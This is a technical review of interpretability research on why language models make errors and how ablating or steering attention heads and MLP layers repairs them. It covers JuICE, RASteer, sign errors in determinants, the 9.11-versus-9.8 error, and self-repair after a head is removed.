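Each of the ten removals had helped on its own. Gains in probability don't sum, even when gains in margin do, but ten independent improvements to the margin should still help more than three.

This is probably because Li and colleagues scored each head while all the others were intact. Once an early head is gone, a later head that used to copy the false answer may support the correct one, so deleting it as well removes that support.

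### JuICE: run the model twice

Their remedy is called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice". It deals with the two problems separately, first by choosing heads that behave consistently and then by changing how it intervenes on them:

1. Take four facts, each written as all three types of prompt. For every head, add or subtract multiples of its own output and measure how the probability of the wanted answer changes.
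2. Discard any head whose change does harm on any of the three types.
3. Add up the scores of the remaining heads. Keep the best few to strengthen and the best few to weaken (five of each in small models, ten in larger ones).
4. Run the unaltered model on a new prompt and save the chosen heads' outputs.
5. Run it again on the same prompt, adding a scaled copy of the saved output to each chosen head.

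If a head produces $h^{(1)}$ in the first run and $h^{(2)}$ in the second, the later layers receive

$$h^{(2)} + \beta\,h^{(1)}$$

The factor $\beta$ is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. Li and colleagues compared JuICE with a version that runs the model once and passes on $(1+\beta)h$. The two versions are identical at the first altered layer but differ in later layers, where $h^{(2)}$ already reflects the earlier changes. With $\beta=-1$, the single-run version is ordinary zero ablation, whereas JuICE subtracts the head's original output from its current output and keeps the difference.

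The next table shows accuracy averaged over the six kinds of fact, with both methods set to favour memory. All the heads came from tests on capitals.

| Model | Method | Clean | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| | PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| | Run once | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| | JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 78.7% | 11.0% | 0.4% |
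| | PH3 | 80.7% | 78.1% | 39.2% |
| | Run once | 80.2% | 77.4% | 73.7% |
| | JuICE | 84.5% | 84.2% | 84.7% |

PH3 repaired many errors in Gemma but also broke correct answers to questions that involved no conflict. Gemma's accuracy on clean questions about authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%, a breakage rate of at least 54%. Under the break-even rule with Gemma's averages, PH3 raises overall accuracy on a mix of clean prompts and prompts with a false passage only if more than about 29% contain a false passage. The same treatment slightly raised Llama 3's clean accuracy, so the damage depends on the model.

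Much of JuICE's advantage comes from choosing heads with consistent effects, since the run-once version uses the same selection and already handles false passages better than PH3. The second run adds 16 to 21 points on the two conflict types for Gemma, but only 3 to 5 for OLMo-7B.

JuICE can also make a model follow its prompt. On five datasets where the prompt was right, it raised Gemma's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2%, but Phi-2's only from 48.3% to 52.2%. JuICE's weakest result was on questions about passages in which the answer had been replaced, where StableLM2-1.6b went from 10.4% to 13.0%. A method that adjusts the output probabilities instead of the heads reached 37.0% on the same questions.

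JuICE's user has to choose in advance whether the model should favor its memory or the context. Li and colleagues tested the memory setting on prompts with false statements or none, and the context setting on prompts the model should follow. A model set to favor its memory might well fail to use a true correction in the prompt. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) avoids a fixed setting by ablating heads only when a detector finds a conflict. JuICE also needs a second run for each prompt, and Li and colleagues have not yet tested it on partly relevant passages.

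Three types of prompt are also a small sample of the ways to state a falsehood. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement fixed and reworded the question, which changed how often Qwen3-14B answered from memory by 95 percentage points. They also put about 128 tokens of plant biology between the statement and the question, which raised Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers from 29% to 93% but lowered the share in some other models. Fouilhé and colleagues did not ablate any heads, but their results make it plausible that a head whose effect is consistent on three types of prompt would reverse on a fourth. With JuICE, Llama 3's average accuracy across both conflict types was about 71% on reworded prompts, compared with about 84% on the original wording.

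### How training could produce heads with two jobs

Li and colleagues used a toy model to show how ordinary training can put both jobs into one head. The model has two layers, each with a single head and no MLP. It learns two tasks that both end with the same query token, $q$:

- **Recall:** a subject $s$, such as China, appears among filler words. The answer is the fact $a_s$ that belongs to it, here Beijing.
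- **Copying:** $q$ also appears earlier in the text, followed by some word. The answer is that word.

One solution uses the first head to mark every token with the identity of the token before it. The second head then has these weights:

$$W_{KQ} = C_1\,\phi'(q)\,\phi(q)^\top + C_2\sum_s \phi(s)\,\phi(q)^\top$$

$$W_{OV} = C_3\sum_k \mu(k)\,\phi(k)^\top + C_4\sum_s \mu(a_s)\,\phi(s)^\top$$

Here $W_{KQ}$ combines the query and key matrices, and $W_{OV}$ the value and output matrices. $\phi$ is a token's embedding, $\mu$ is the vector that raises its logit, $k$ runs over the filler words, and $\phi'(q)$ marks a token that follows $q$. At the final $q$, the $C_1$ term directs attention to the word after the earlier $q$, and the $C_2$ term directs it to any subject. The $C_3$ term copies a filler word that the head attends to, and the $C_4$ term writes the fact about a subject.

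Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the usual training loss can learn these weights from zero in two steps. The first step trains $W_{OV}$ to link tokens to their answers. The second trains $W_{KQ}$ to attend to the tokens that now produce the right answers. Each task adds terms to the same matrices, but these terms barely interfere because the token vectors are orthogonal. The proof assumes a perfect first head and a simplified form of attention.

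No training text in this setup contains both a subject and an earlier $q$, so the loss never penalises the head for combining the jobs. The trouble starts when a prompt contains both. The head then divides its attention, and the model gives the learned answer only if

$$e^{C_1}C_3 < e^{C_2}C_4$$

The paper predicts that these strengths depend on how often each task appeared in training. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that models keep to the capital they learned more often for countries common in the training data. Fouilhé and colleagues found such a pattern in 17 of their 31 models.

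The toy model shows that one head can learn both jobs. But its second layer has only one head, which has to do both, so the result does not show that a large model would combine the jobs when it could split them between heads.

It also shows how two removals can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the final $q$ the second head's attention is proportional to 150 for the word after the earlier $q$, 20 for the subject and 1 for each of ten other tokens. With $C_3=C_4=1$, the logits are:

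| Change | Prompt's answer | Learned answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| First head removed | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Both heads removed | 0 | 0 |
| JuICE with $\beta=-1$ on both heads | −0.80 | 0.53 |

When tested one at a time, both heads look like context heads, because the prompt's answer loses its lead when either one is removed. But the second head needs the first head's marks to find the word after $q$. When the first head is removed, the second attends mostly to the subject and supports the learned answer. Removing both heads leaves the model guessing at random. JuICE avoids this by subtracting the second head's original output, which mostly supported the prompt's answer, from its new output, which mostly supports the learned answer.

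### When both answers come from memory

A model can also learn two contradictory facts during training, in which case neither answer comes from the prompt. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts by training four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography with a different university or employer. They ran a similar experiment with real facts from the DynamicQA dataset, some of which they paired with altered versions.

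For each conflict in which a model gave the second answer, they tried to switch it to the first. They listed the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer's logit, then either zeroed the heads behind the second answer or used JuICE to amplify those behind the first. They then repeated both interventions, excluding heads that appeared on both lists. This left about 5 to 14 heads on average, so more than half of the top 30 had supported both answers.

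The table shows the share of answers that switched, before and after dropping the shared heads.

| Model | Ablation, invented people | Ablation, real facts | JuICE, invented people | JuICE, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 65% → 67% | 43% → 41% | 96% → 98% | 78% → 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43% → 84% | 46% → 41% | 92% → 99% | 57% → 73% |
| OPT-2.7B | 48% → 99% | 52% → 51% | 99% → 100% | 68% → 87% |
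| Qwen3-4B | 43% → 82% | 33% → 20% | 84% → 97% | 48% → 56% |

Excluding the shared heads from ablation made it far more effective on invented people in three of the four models, but slightly or clearly less effective on real facts. A head that raises both answers' logits equally does not change the margin between them. It may promote university names in general, in which case deleting it also weakens the wanted answer. Fewer specialised heads were left to remove for real facts, which Pham and colleagues think partly explains the difference. JuICE did at least as well with the filtering as without it in every case.

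The success rate counts only the switches the researchers wanted, so it doesn't show how often the method breaks correct answers about people with a single, consistent biography. The method also requires both candidate answers in advance and picks new heads for each conflict. Pham and colleagues did look for heads that were important in at least half of the conflicts, which a fixed repair would need, and replaced their outputs with those from a model trained without the contradictions. This switched 5% to 52% of the answers about invented people, depending on the model, and 3% to 29% of the answers about real facts.

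## Errors produced by the same components as correct answers

Models also make mistakes when nothing in the prompt contradicts what they learned. They close the wrong number of brackets in code, write a minus sign where a plus belongs, or call 9.11 larger than 9.8. Researchers have traced each of these errors to components that, they report, also produce right answers. Only the work on sign errors involved ablating attention heads, and the ablation changed almost nothing.

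### Closing parentheses

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Their prompts ended in unfinished lines of Python such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. Each model's vocabulary has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model has to pick one of the four. Rai and colleagues built a set of prompts for each answer, varying only the three-digit number within a set.

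Every model got at least 99% right when the answer was one or two parentheses. The longer answers were harder:

| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each head and MLP neuron to see which of the four tokens it raised most. They counted a component as accurate on a set of prompts if it raised the right token most on at least 70% of them. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were accurate on one set, six on two sets and one on all four.

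One head in layer 30 of CodeLlama picked the right token almost every time, while the full model averaged 96% accuracy. The head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. So the model contained a nearly perfect signal, but other components sometimes outweighed that signal.

The less reliable components, which Rai and colleagues call "faulty", can cause errors on one set of prompts and still be useful on another. A head that raises the score of a single parenthesis most on every prompt is right whenever the answer is one parenthesis and wrong otherwise. Deleting it to help with longer answers would also remove support for the single-parenthesis answers.

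Rai and colleagues next checked whether each component promotes the right token selectively. They counted a token as promoted if the component gave it at least half the logit of its top token. Recall is how often a component promotes a token when that token is the answer, and precision is how often the token is the answer when the component promotes it. Most components scored low on both, a few had high recall, and none had high precision. They call this noisy promotion.

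One MLP neuron in CodeLlama shows how the same component can contribute to both correct answers and errors. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. This neuron's vector raises the tokens for three and four parentheses and lowers the token for one. Its coefficient averages 1.29 when the answer is four parentheses and −1.04 when the answer is one. The negative coefficient reverses the vector's effects, so the neuron helps with both answers. But because the vector is fixed, whenever the neuron raises the four-parenthesis token, it also raises the three-parenthesis token.

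A component with low precision can still be useful, because the model's answer depends on the margin between the logits of the correct and incorrect tokens. Suppose four parentheses is the correct answer, and a head adds 5 to the logit for four and 4 to the logit for three. The head promotes both answers but still adds 1 to the margin.

### Strengthening the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues' remedy, RASteer, strengthens the good heads and leaves the bad ones unchanged. It ranks heads by how many sets they are accurate on, and breaks ties with a score that combines precision and recall. Then it multiplies the top heads' output at every token by a factor between 1.1 and 2. It boosts the same heads by the same factor on every prompt, so the user does not have to know how many parentheses are needed.

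In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both the three- and four-parenthesis sets. Five heads were enough for three parentheses, whereas strengthening 60 MLP neurons had no effect on that set. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every set, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Rai and colleagues investigated this exception but could not explain it. Accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed nearly perfect, so the breakage rate there was close to zero.

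The formula for scaling a head, $m(s) = r + s\,h$, helps explain why this was so safe. If a head's contribution $h$ is positive on a prompt, increasing $s$ always raises the margin, so it can correct a wrong answer without breaking a right one. For example, if the rest of the model contributes $r = -3$ and the reliable heads contribute $h = +2$, the margin is −1. Scaling those heads by 1.6 raises the margin to +0.2.

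Weakening the heads that favour the wrong token may damage correct answers, because many of these heads favour the right token on other prompts. Rai and colleagues showed that reliable heads can outweigh the rest of GPT-2 XL, but they did not test whether weakening or deleting the unreliable heads would repair the same errors.

To look for side effects, the researchers strengthened 20 heads in each of the three largest models and ran HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. CodeLlama's score fell from 30.48% to 29.87% and Pythia's rose from 10.36% to 10.97%, a change of one problem each. Llama2's score rose from 11.58% to 17.07%, or nine problems. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 points. These are net changes, so some answers that had been correct could have become wrong even where the score rose.

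### Why five more heads ruined the repair

Some heads matter for the task but are not safe to strengthen. Rai and colleagues used activation patching to find heads that the task depends on. Some of these heads act at earlier tokens and affect the answer only by passing information to later components.

In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening the ten best RASteer heads gave about 100% accuracy on four parentheses. When Rai and colleagues also strengthened five of the heads that act at earlier tokens, accuracy fell to 4%. Adding five more brought accuracy close to zero.

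They suggest that strengthening such heads makes the model unstable. A plausible reason is that a head at the last token mostly adds to the final sum, whereas an earlier head also changes the input to later heads. Those later heads learned to respond to a signal of a certain size. When the signal grows, they may attend to different tokens, which changes both $r$ and $h$, so the simple formula no longer holds.

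Boosting a head can also repair an error that the head did little to cause. In Pythia, Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four heads, and boosting either set gave about 100% accuracy. The model has several copies of the useful signal, so a successful boost does not identify a unique cause.

RASteer had weaker effects on arithmetic with two whole numbers. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.41% to 34.66%, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy on addition rose only from 82.33% to 84.33%. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction, perhaps because it has no reliable heads for them.

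The parentheses results may also be better than they would be on ordinary code. Rai and colleagues chose the heads and tested the method using prompts with the same template but different numbers. They acknowledge that this synthetic data may exaggerate how well the method works.

### One wrong sign in a long calculation

The parentheses errors came from a contest that involved many heads. In mathematics, a similar one-token error seems to come mostly from MLP layers.

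*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) describes a case where Qwen-2.5-72B miscalculated the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. The method adds four terms with alternating signs. Qwen put a minus instead of a plus before the third term, which changed its contribution from −120 to +120. The rest of the arithmetic was correct, but this error made the answer 323 instead of 83.

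Agarwal and colleagues collected 3,253 solutions to problems on determinants and integration by parts, a calculus technique that introduces a new minus sign with each use. The solutions came from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, and slightly under half contained a sign error. The researchers used 1,000 solutions to choose which layers to target and kept the other 2,253 for testing. They also set their predictions in advance, and 23 of the 29 they could score were correct.

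For each solution, they replayed the model's own text up to the token before the sign, then measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's logit. The lead equals the margin on a correct answer and the negative of the margin on an error, so an intervention repairs an error when it pushes the lead below zero.

Depending on the model and the task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of the errors with a clear lead. It peaked just as late on correct answers, except for Gemma's determinants. Direct logit attribution assigned most of the contribution to a few late MLP layers, the same ones for right and wrong signs. The table shows the average contribution of two of these layers to the sign that the model wrote in a determinant.

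| MLP layer | Wrong minus | Right minus | Wrong plus | Right plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | +1.74 | +1.72 | −0.72 | −1.02 |
| Llama, layer 79 | +1.13 | +2.76 | +2.99 | +3.38 |

Qwen's layer 75 pushes towards a minus on all four kinds of solution, almost equally hard whether the minus is right or wrong. Agarwal and colleagues call such a layer a stamp. Qwen can still write a plus because layer 77 pushes the other way on the solutions where a plus is written. Llama's layer 79 is an amplifier, which pushes towards whichever sign is already ahead.

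A preference for minus signs may be another rule that is usually right. Mathematical text marks negative results with a minus but rarely marks positive ones with a plus, so a model is trained on far more minuses than pluses where a sign could go. In the collected errors, wrong minuses outnumbered wrong pluses by 1,037 to 491. One of Qwen's stamps was already present before the model's chat training, which fits this explanation. But Agarwal and colleagues did not count signs in any training data, and they ran this comparison only on Qwen.

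### Removing heads barely changes the sign

Agarwal and colleagues picked 5 to 12 candidate heads per model and ablated them one at a time. In their main results, the largest drop in the wrong sign's average lead was 0.46 logits, from ablating a head in Phi-4, but the effect vanished when they repeated the test. No single-head ablation changed a sign. In Qwen, they also zeroed every head in layer 77 at once, which corrected none of 191 wrong determinants.

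Gemma was a partial exception on integration by parts. In the initial batch of solutions, removing one head lowered the wrong sign's lead by 1.01 logits and removing another raised it by 1.36. On the test batch, these effects shrank to −0.45 and +0.51. Zeroing all the heads that seemed to support the wrong sign changed the sign in 5 of 73 test errors. These heads contributed almost nothing directly, so they must have acted through later MLP layers.

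The Gemma result shows that the search could miss earlier heads that supply the MLP layers with information, because Agarwal and colleagues ranked heads by their direct contributions in the last 13 layers. Such heads must exist, because an MLP layer can only reflect which term of the determinant comes next if attention has brought that information to the token. In Llama, the candidates were 12 of 5,120 heads. The experiments are evidence against a late head writing the wrong sign, but an earlier head could still pass on misleading information.

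Removing the sign-related part of a single MLP layer's output also had little effect except in Llama, with the largest average effect on the test errors in the other models being 0.63 logits. Removing it from five layers at once lowered the wrong sign's lead in Llama by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integration by parts. Several layers push in the same direction, and self-repair can offset part of the loss of one, although *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found it imperfect and noisy.

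### Subtracting the minus direction

Agarwal and colleagues then tried to change the sign by steering. They took the unembedding vector for the minus token, subtracted the one for the plus token, adjusted for the final normalisation and scaled the result to length one. Call this direction $\hat{d}$. At two late MLP layers, they replaced the output $v$ with

$$v' = v - \alpha\,(v \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

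Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the layer's direct push towards either sign and leaves the rest of its output unchanged. Setting $\alpha = 3$ reverses the push and doubles its size, because the part along $\hat{d}$ is multiplied by $1 - 3 = -2$. Using a random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 wrong minuses.

These are the results for determinants with $\alpha = 3$:

| Model | Wrong minuses changed | Right minuses broken | Wrong pluses changed | Right pluses broken |
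|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 84 | 74 of 126 | 2 of 131 | 6 of 62 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11 of 39 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 104 | 0 of 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 | 131 of 138 | 29 of 68 | 0 of 72 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 of 185 | 92 of 147 | 21 of 38 | 42 of 53 |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 23 |

In Llama, the subtraction broke 95% of the correct minus signs and none of the correct plus signs. It changed 42 wrong minus signs, but only 33 of those changes were real repairs, which is 27% of all the wrong minus signs. At these rates, the intervention would fix more signs than it broke only if wrong minus signs outnumbered correct ones by more than about 3.5 to 1. Llama solved 81% of the determinants correctly, so correct minus signs are much more common than wrong ones.

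The 72 pluses that the subtraction left unchanged suggest that the direction represents "minus", whether or not minus is correct. But the subtraction also changed 29 of 68 wrong pluses in Llama, so it affects more than minuses. In Mistral, it made some correct pluses and some correct minuses wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues replaced the output of late layers in Llama with the average output from correct solutions that had the same written sign. This repaired 8 of 189 errors at layer 79 and none at layer 77. If the late layers produced something specific to errors, the replacement should have repaired more of them.

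Results for integration by parts were more mixed. In Llama, the subtraction repaired 21 of 26 wrong minus signs but broke all 24 correct ones. In Qwen, it repaired 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and broke none of the 50 correct ones, even though it targeted the same two layers where it had done so much damage on determinants. So sharing a component does not always force a trade-off. Like scaling a head, subtraction can fix errors without breaking correct answers if the correct answers have a large enough margin, which may be what happened in Qwen.

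A permanent change could do more damage than these figures suggest because it would affect every sign the model writes, whereas the intervention acted on one marked sign per solution. When Agarwal and colleagues let the models finish their solutions, high doses often left no readable final answer.

### Why Phi-4 hardly responded

Phi-4's errors were the easiest to locate, because 97% of those on determinants and all of those on integration by parts peaked late. But they were also the hardest to change, since the subtraction changed just 6 of 173 wrong minus signs on determinants and 4 of 108 on integration by parts.

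Part of the reason is that Phi-4 was very confident in its wrong signs. On determinants, their median lead over the correct signs was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The highest standard dose of the intervention cut the lead to about 58% of its original size, which is not enough to take a large lead below zero.

In Phi-4, the push towards the wrong sign on determinants also came from about 15 late MLP layers. The two that Agarwal and colleagues steered supplied only 19% of the MLP layers' total push. Ablating all 15 lowered the wrong sign's lead by just 1.34 logits on average.

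Much higher doses did have an effect: $\alpha = 12$ at a single layer changed 12 of 57 signs in wrong determinants. The direction therefore affects the sign in Phi-4 too, but knowing where the model writes the sign did not predict how hard the sign would be to change. Earlier research had found the same problem with edits to a model's weights.

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

A third study reports that attention heads can repair a numerical error, but its evidence is much weaker. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. According to the main text, the model always answers wrongly when the prompt starts with "Q:" and ends with "A:", but always correctly when the same question is followed by "Answer:".

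Tokenisation is a common explanation for this kind of error, but it cannot alone explain why the answer changes between Sandoval's two prompts, because the question itself is identical in both. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11". A model that compares only the last parts of 9.11 and 9.9 would compare 11 with 9 and wrongly pick 9.11.

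Sandoval used a sparse autoencoder, like those that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, to compare the 20 most active features on the failing prompt with the 20 most active on the working one. The prompts shared only two of these features at layer 7, but 16 at layer 10. Some shared features differed in strength. At layer 13, for example, one reached 15.1 on the failing prompt and 9.8 on the working one. Sandoval concludes that the model uses the same features at different strengths for right and wrong answers.

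This interpretation is reasonable, but the overlap alone is weak support for it. The two prompts contain almost the same words, so we would expect them to share many features whatever the model answered. Comparing two differently worded prompts that the model answers correctly would show how much overlap is normal.

Sandoval also tried to fix the error by changing eight neurons that were more active on the failing prompt. He set them to fixed values between 0 and −5 in one experiment and steered them towards their activity on the working prompt in another. Neither fixed the error, which Sandoval takes as further evidence that right and wrong answers are entangled. However, most of these neurons behaved almost identically on the two prompts, as neurons unrelated to the error would.

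An earlier experiment suggests that part of the error may be separable from the correct answers. Sandoval notes that the developers of Monitor, a tool for inspecting neurons, reduced the error rate by 21% when they suppressed neurons linked to the September 11 attacks and Bible verses.

### Transplanting the attention output

Sandoval corrected the model's answer on the failing prompt by inserting the output that layer 10's attention heads had produced on the working prompt. Doing the reverse made the model answer wrongly on the prompt that normally works. The same replacement failed at layers 9 and 11, and replacing the output of a whole layer produced gibberish.

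If these results hold up, layer 10's attention output determines the answer on these two prompts. They still would not show that deleting any of the layer's heads helps, because the transplant replaces the heads' output with something useful.

Sandoval also tested the repair on only five pairs of numbers, and the model made the error on only two of them. The transplant fixed 9.8 versus 9.11 but failed on 10.9 versus 10.11, yet the paper describes this as success on 80% of the pairs. The paper also reports 1,000 successful trials out of 1,000, but the model ran at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, so the trials repeat one calculation and add almost no evidence.

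Several details contradict each other:

- An appendix gives the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works, while the main text gives it as the one that fails.
- One passage says that the transplant copies what the heads write, and another says that it copies their attention weights. These are different interventions.
- A table reports error rates such as 85% and 95% from ten runs per model, which ten yes-or-no results cannot produce.

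The copying method is also hard to interpret because it matches tokens by their position number. The "Q:" at the start of one prompt shifts every later word, so the method copies information about one word to the position of another.

### The odd and even heads

Sandoval reports that only layer 10's even-numbered heads can repair the error, that any eight of the 16 are enough, and that seven or fewer always fail. But one figure in the paper shows each even-numbered head succeeding alone, and Sandoval writes in the introduction that the repair needs all 32 heads.

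The size of the experiment also raises a question about its computing time. Sandoval reports testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, with 50 trials per combination. That is 131,070 combinations and about 6.6 million runs. Finishing them in the reported four to five hours would require more than 360 runs per second.

There is also no known reason why it should matter whether a head's number is odd or even. The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, so renumbering the heads leaves the model unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B arranges its heads in groups of four that share some matrices, but each group contains two even and two odd heads. If training assigned 16 of the 32 heads to number comparison without regard to their numbering, the chance that they would be exactly the even ones is about 1 in 600 million.

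Evidence from other models also suggests that a head's number has little bearing on what the head does. *LEMON* (2026) compared an attention signal linked to hallucination in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. At layer 30, head 13, the signal was close to its maximum in Llama but vanished in Mistral, and the overall patterns in the two models were uncorrelated. One particular model could still have an odd/even split, but an artefact of the test seems a more likely explanation than a general rule about transformers.

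No independent replication appears to have been published. *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a notice from Sandoval's university, NYU Tandon, says that the repair produces a 60% improvement in accuracy and leaves overall performance unaffected. The paper supports neither claim, and its 60% figure is the share of the attention pattern that the transplant has to replace.

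Better evidence supports the broader idea that a model can represent a comparison correctly and still give the wrong answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. The models answered only 50% to 70% correctly, where chance is 50%. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified the larger number much more accurately. These tests used different numbers and did not identify particular heads, so they do not support Sandoval's specific repair.

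### Shared parts with different strengths

In all three studies, much of the difference between right and wrong answers came from how strongly the model used shared components. GPT-2 XL went from always wrong to almost always right when ten of its existing heads became at most twice as strong. Qwen's layer 75 pushed towards a minus about equally strongly whether the minus was right or wrong, so the outcome depended on what other layers added. Sandoval's feature comparison suggests the same, but is far less reliable.

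Choosing what to change therefore matters more than finding a component that is active during the error. A head that supports the right answer on many kinds of prompt can be safe to strengthen. Removing a component that supports one answer whether or not that answer is right, like Qwen's layer 75, is risky because some correct answers depend on that support.

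## How the rest of the model responds to a missing head

When a head is removed, some later components compensate for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. Others depend on the head's output and malfunction without it. An engineer who removes a head to fix an error may therefore see no effect, or may see new errors on inputs that seemed unrelated to that head.

### Comparing direct and total effects

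Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct effect on an answer, and ablation measures its total effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation should also disrupt later components that use the missing output.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect, which is how much it would have fallen if the rest of the model had not responded to the change.

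Two changes accounted for the difference. First, a later attention layer contributed more. In one example, ablating layer 18 raised the contribution of layer 20. Second, late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. After ablations at middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers did more of the compensating after early ablations, and MLP layers did more after late ones.

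Another component takes over the head's job only in the first change. As an example of the second, suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the MLP layer's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1.

### Repair of single heads

A whole attention layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead, in several families of models and on ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as

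$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 goes and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated on average when one was removed. This self-repair was rarely complete, and it varied greatly between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

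Part of the repair comes from the normalisation step at the end of the model, which divides the final vector by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens that vector, so the step scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The step rescales all the logits together, which changes the size of the margin but hardly ever its sign, so it matters less than it seems for correcting an answer.

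Another part comes from small groups of MLP neurons that had been cancelling the head's output. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved varied by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens.

### Is compensation already there before the ablation?

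Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the compensating components do nothing new after an ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two MLP neurons per model that accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Then they weakened or reversed the signal in those neurons by degrees and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

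$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, from 1 in the intact model through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the opposite signal), and "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is absent. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, because it opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. If a component were a backup that switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump.

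Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In this account, the opposition already exists before an ablation, which only releases it. The normalisation step explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest.

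The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ahmad and colleagues used one narrow task and selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. A simple rule could hold for that task even if self-repair looks noisy on arbitrary text, because each token involves a different mix of opposing signals.

Opposition between components also seems common in normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote something similar to the missing output, especially early in the model. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so it cannot explain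 the self-repair that others have measured in GPT-2.

### When a removal changes nothing

Self-repair has an awkward consequence for anyone trying to fix an error. In the earlier notation, a head adds $h$ to a margin of $r$. If later components make up a share $c$ of $h$, removing the head leaves a margin of

$$r + h - (1-c)h = r + c\,h$$

This is the margin one would get by scaling the head by $c$ in a model that did not compensate.

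In the earlier worked example, a head caused all 100 errors, with $r = +0.5$ and $h = -1.5$. If later components make up 70% of its contribution, removing it changes no answers. The margin on the errors moves from −1 to −0.55, so they all stay wrong, and the 300 answers that depended on the head stay right, with a margin of +0.9.

The 70% is borrowed from whole layers in Chinchilla, and the studies above mostly measured support for correct answers. Nobody seems to have measured how fully models compensate for heads that cause errors. But a component that opposes whichever token is ahead would oppose a wrong one too, so some compensation is likely. (The sign errors that Agarwal and colleagues studied were also hard to remove, partly because several layers wrote the same sign.)

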